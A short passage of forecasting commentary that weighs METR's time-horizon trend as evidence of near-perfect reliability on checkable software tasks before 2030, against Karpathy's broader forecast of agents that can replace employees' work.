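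If the trend continues, 99% reliability before 2030 looks more likely than not for short software tasks that a program can check. Karpathy's forecast was broader. It concerned an agent that can take over an employee's work, which is varied and often can't be checked that way, and METR's time horizons are weak evidence of when such an agent will arrive.
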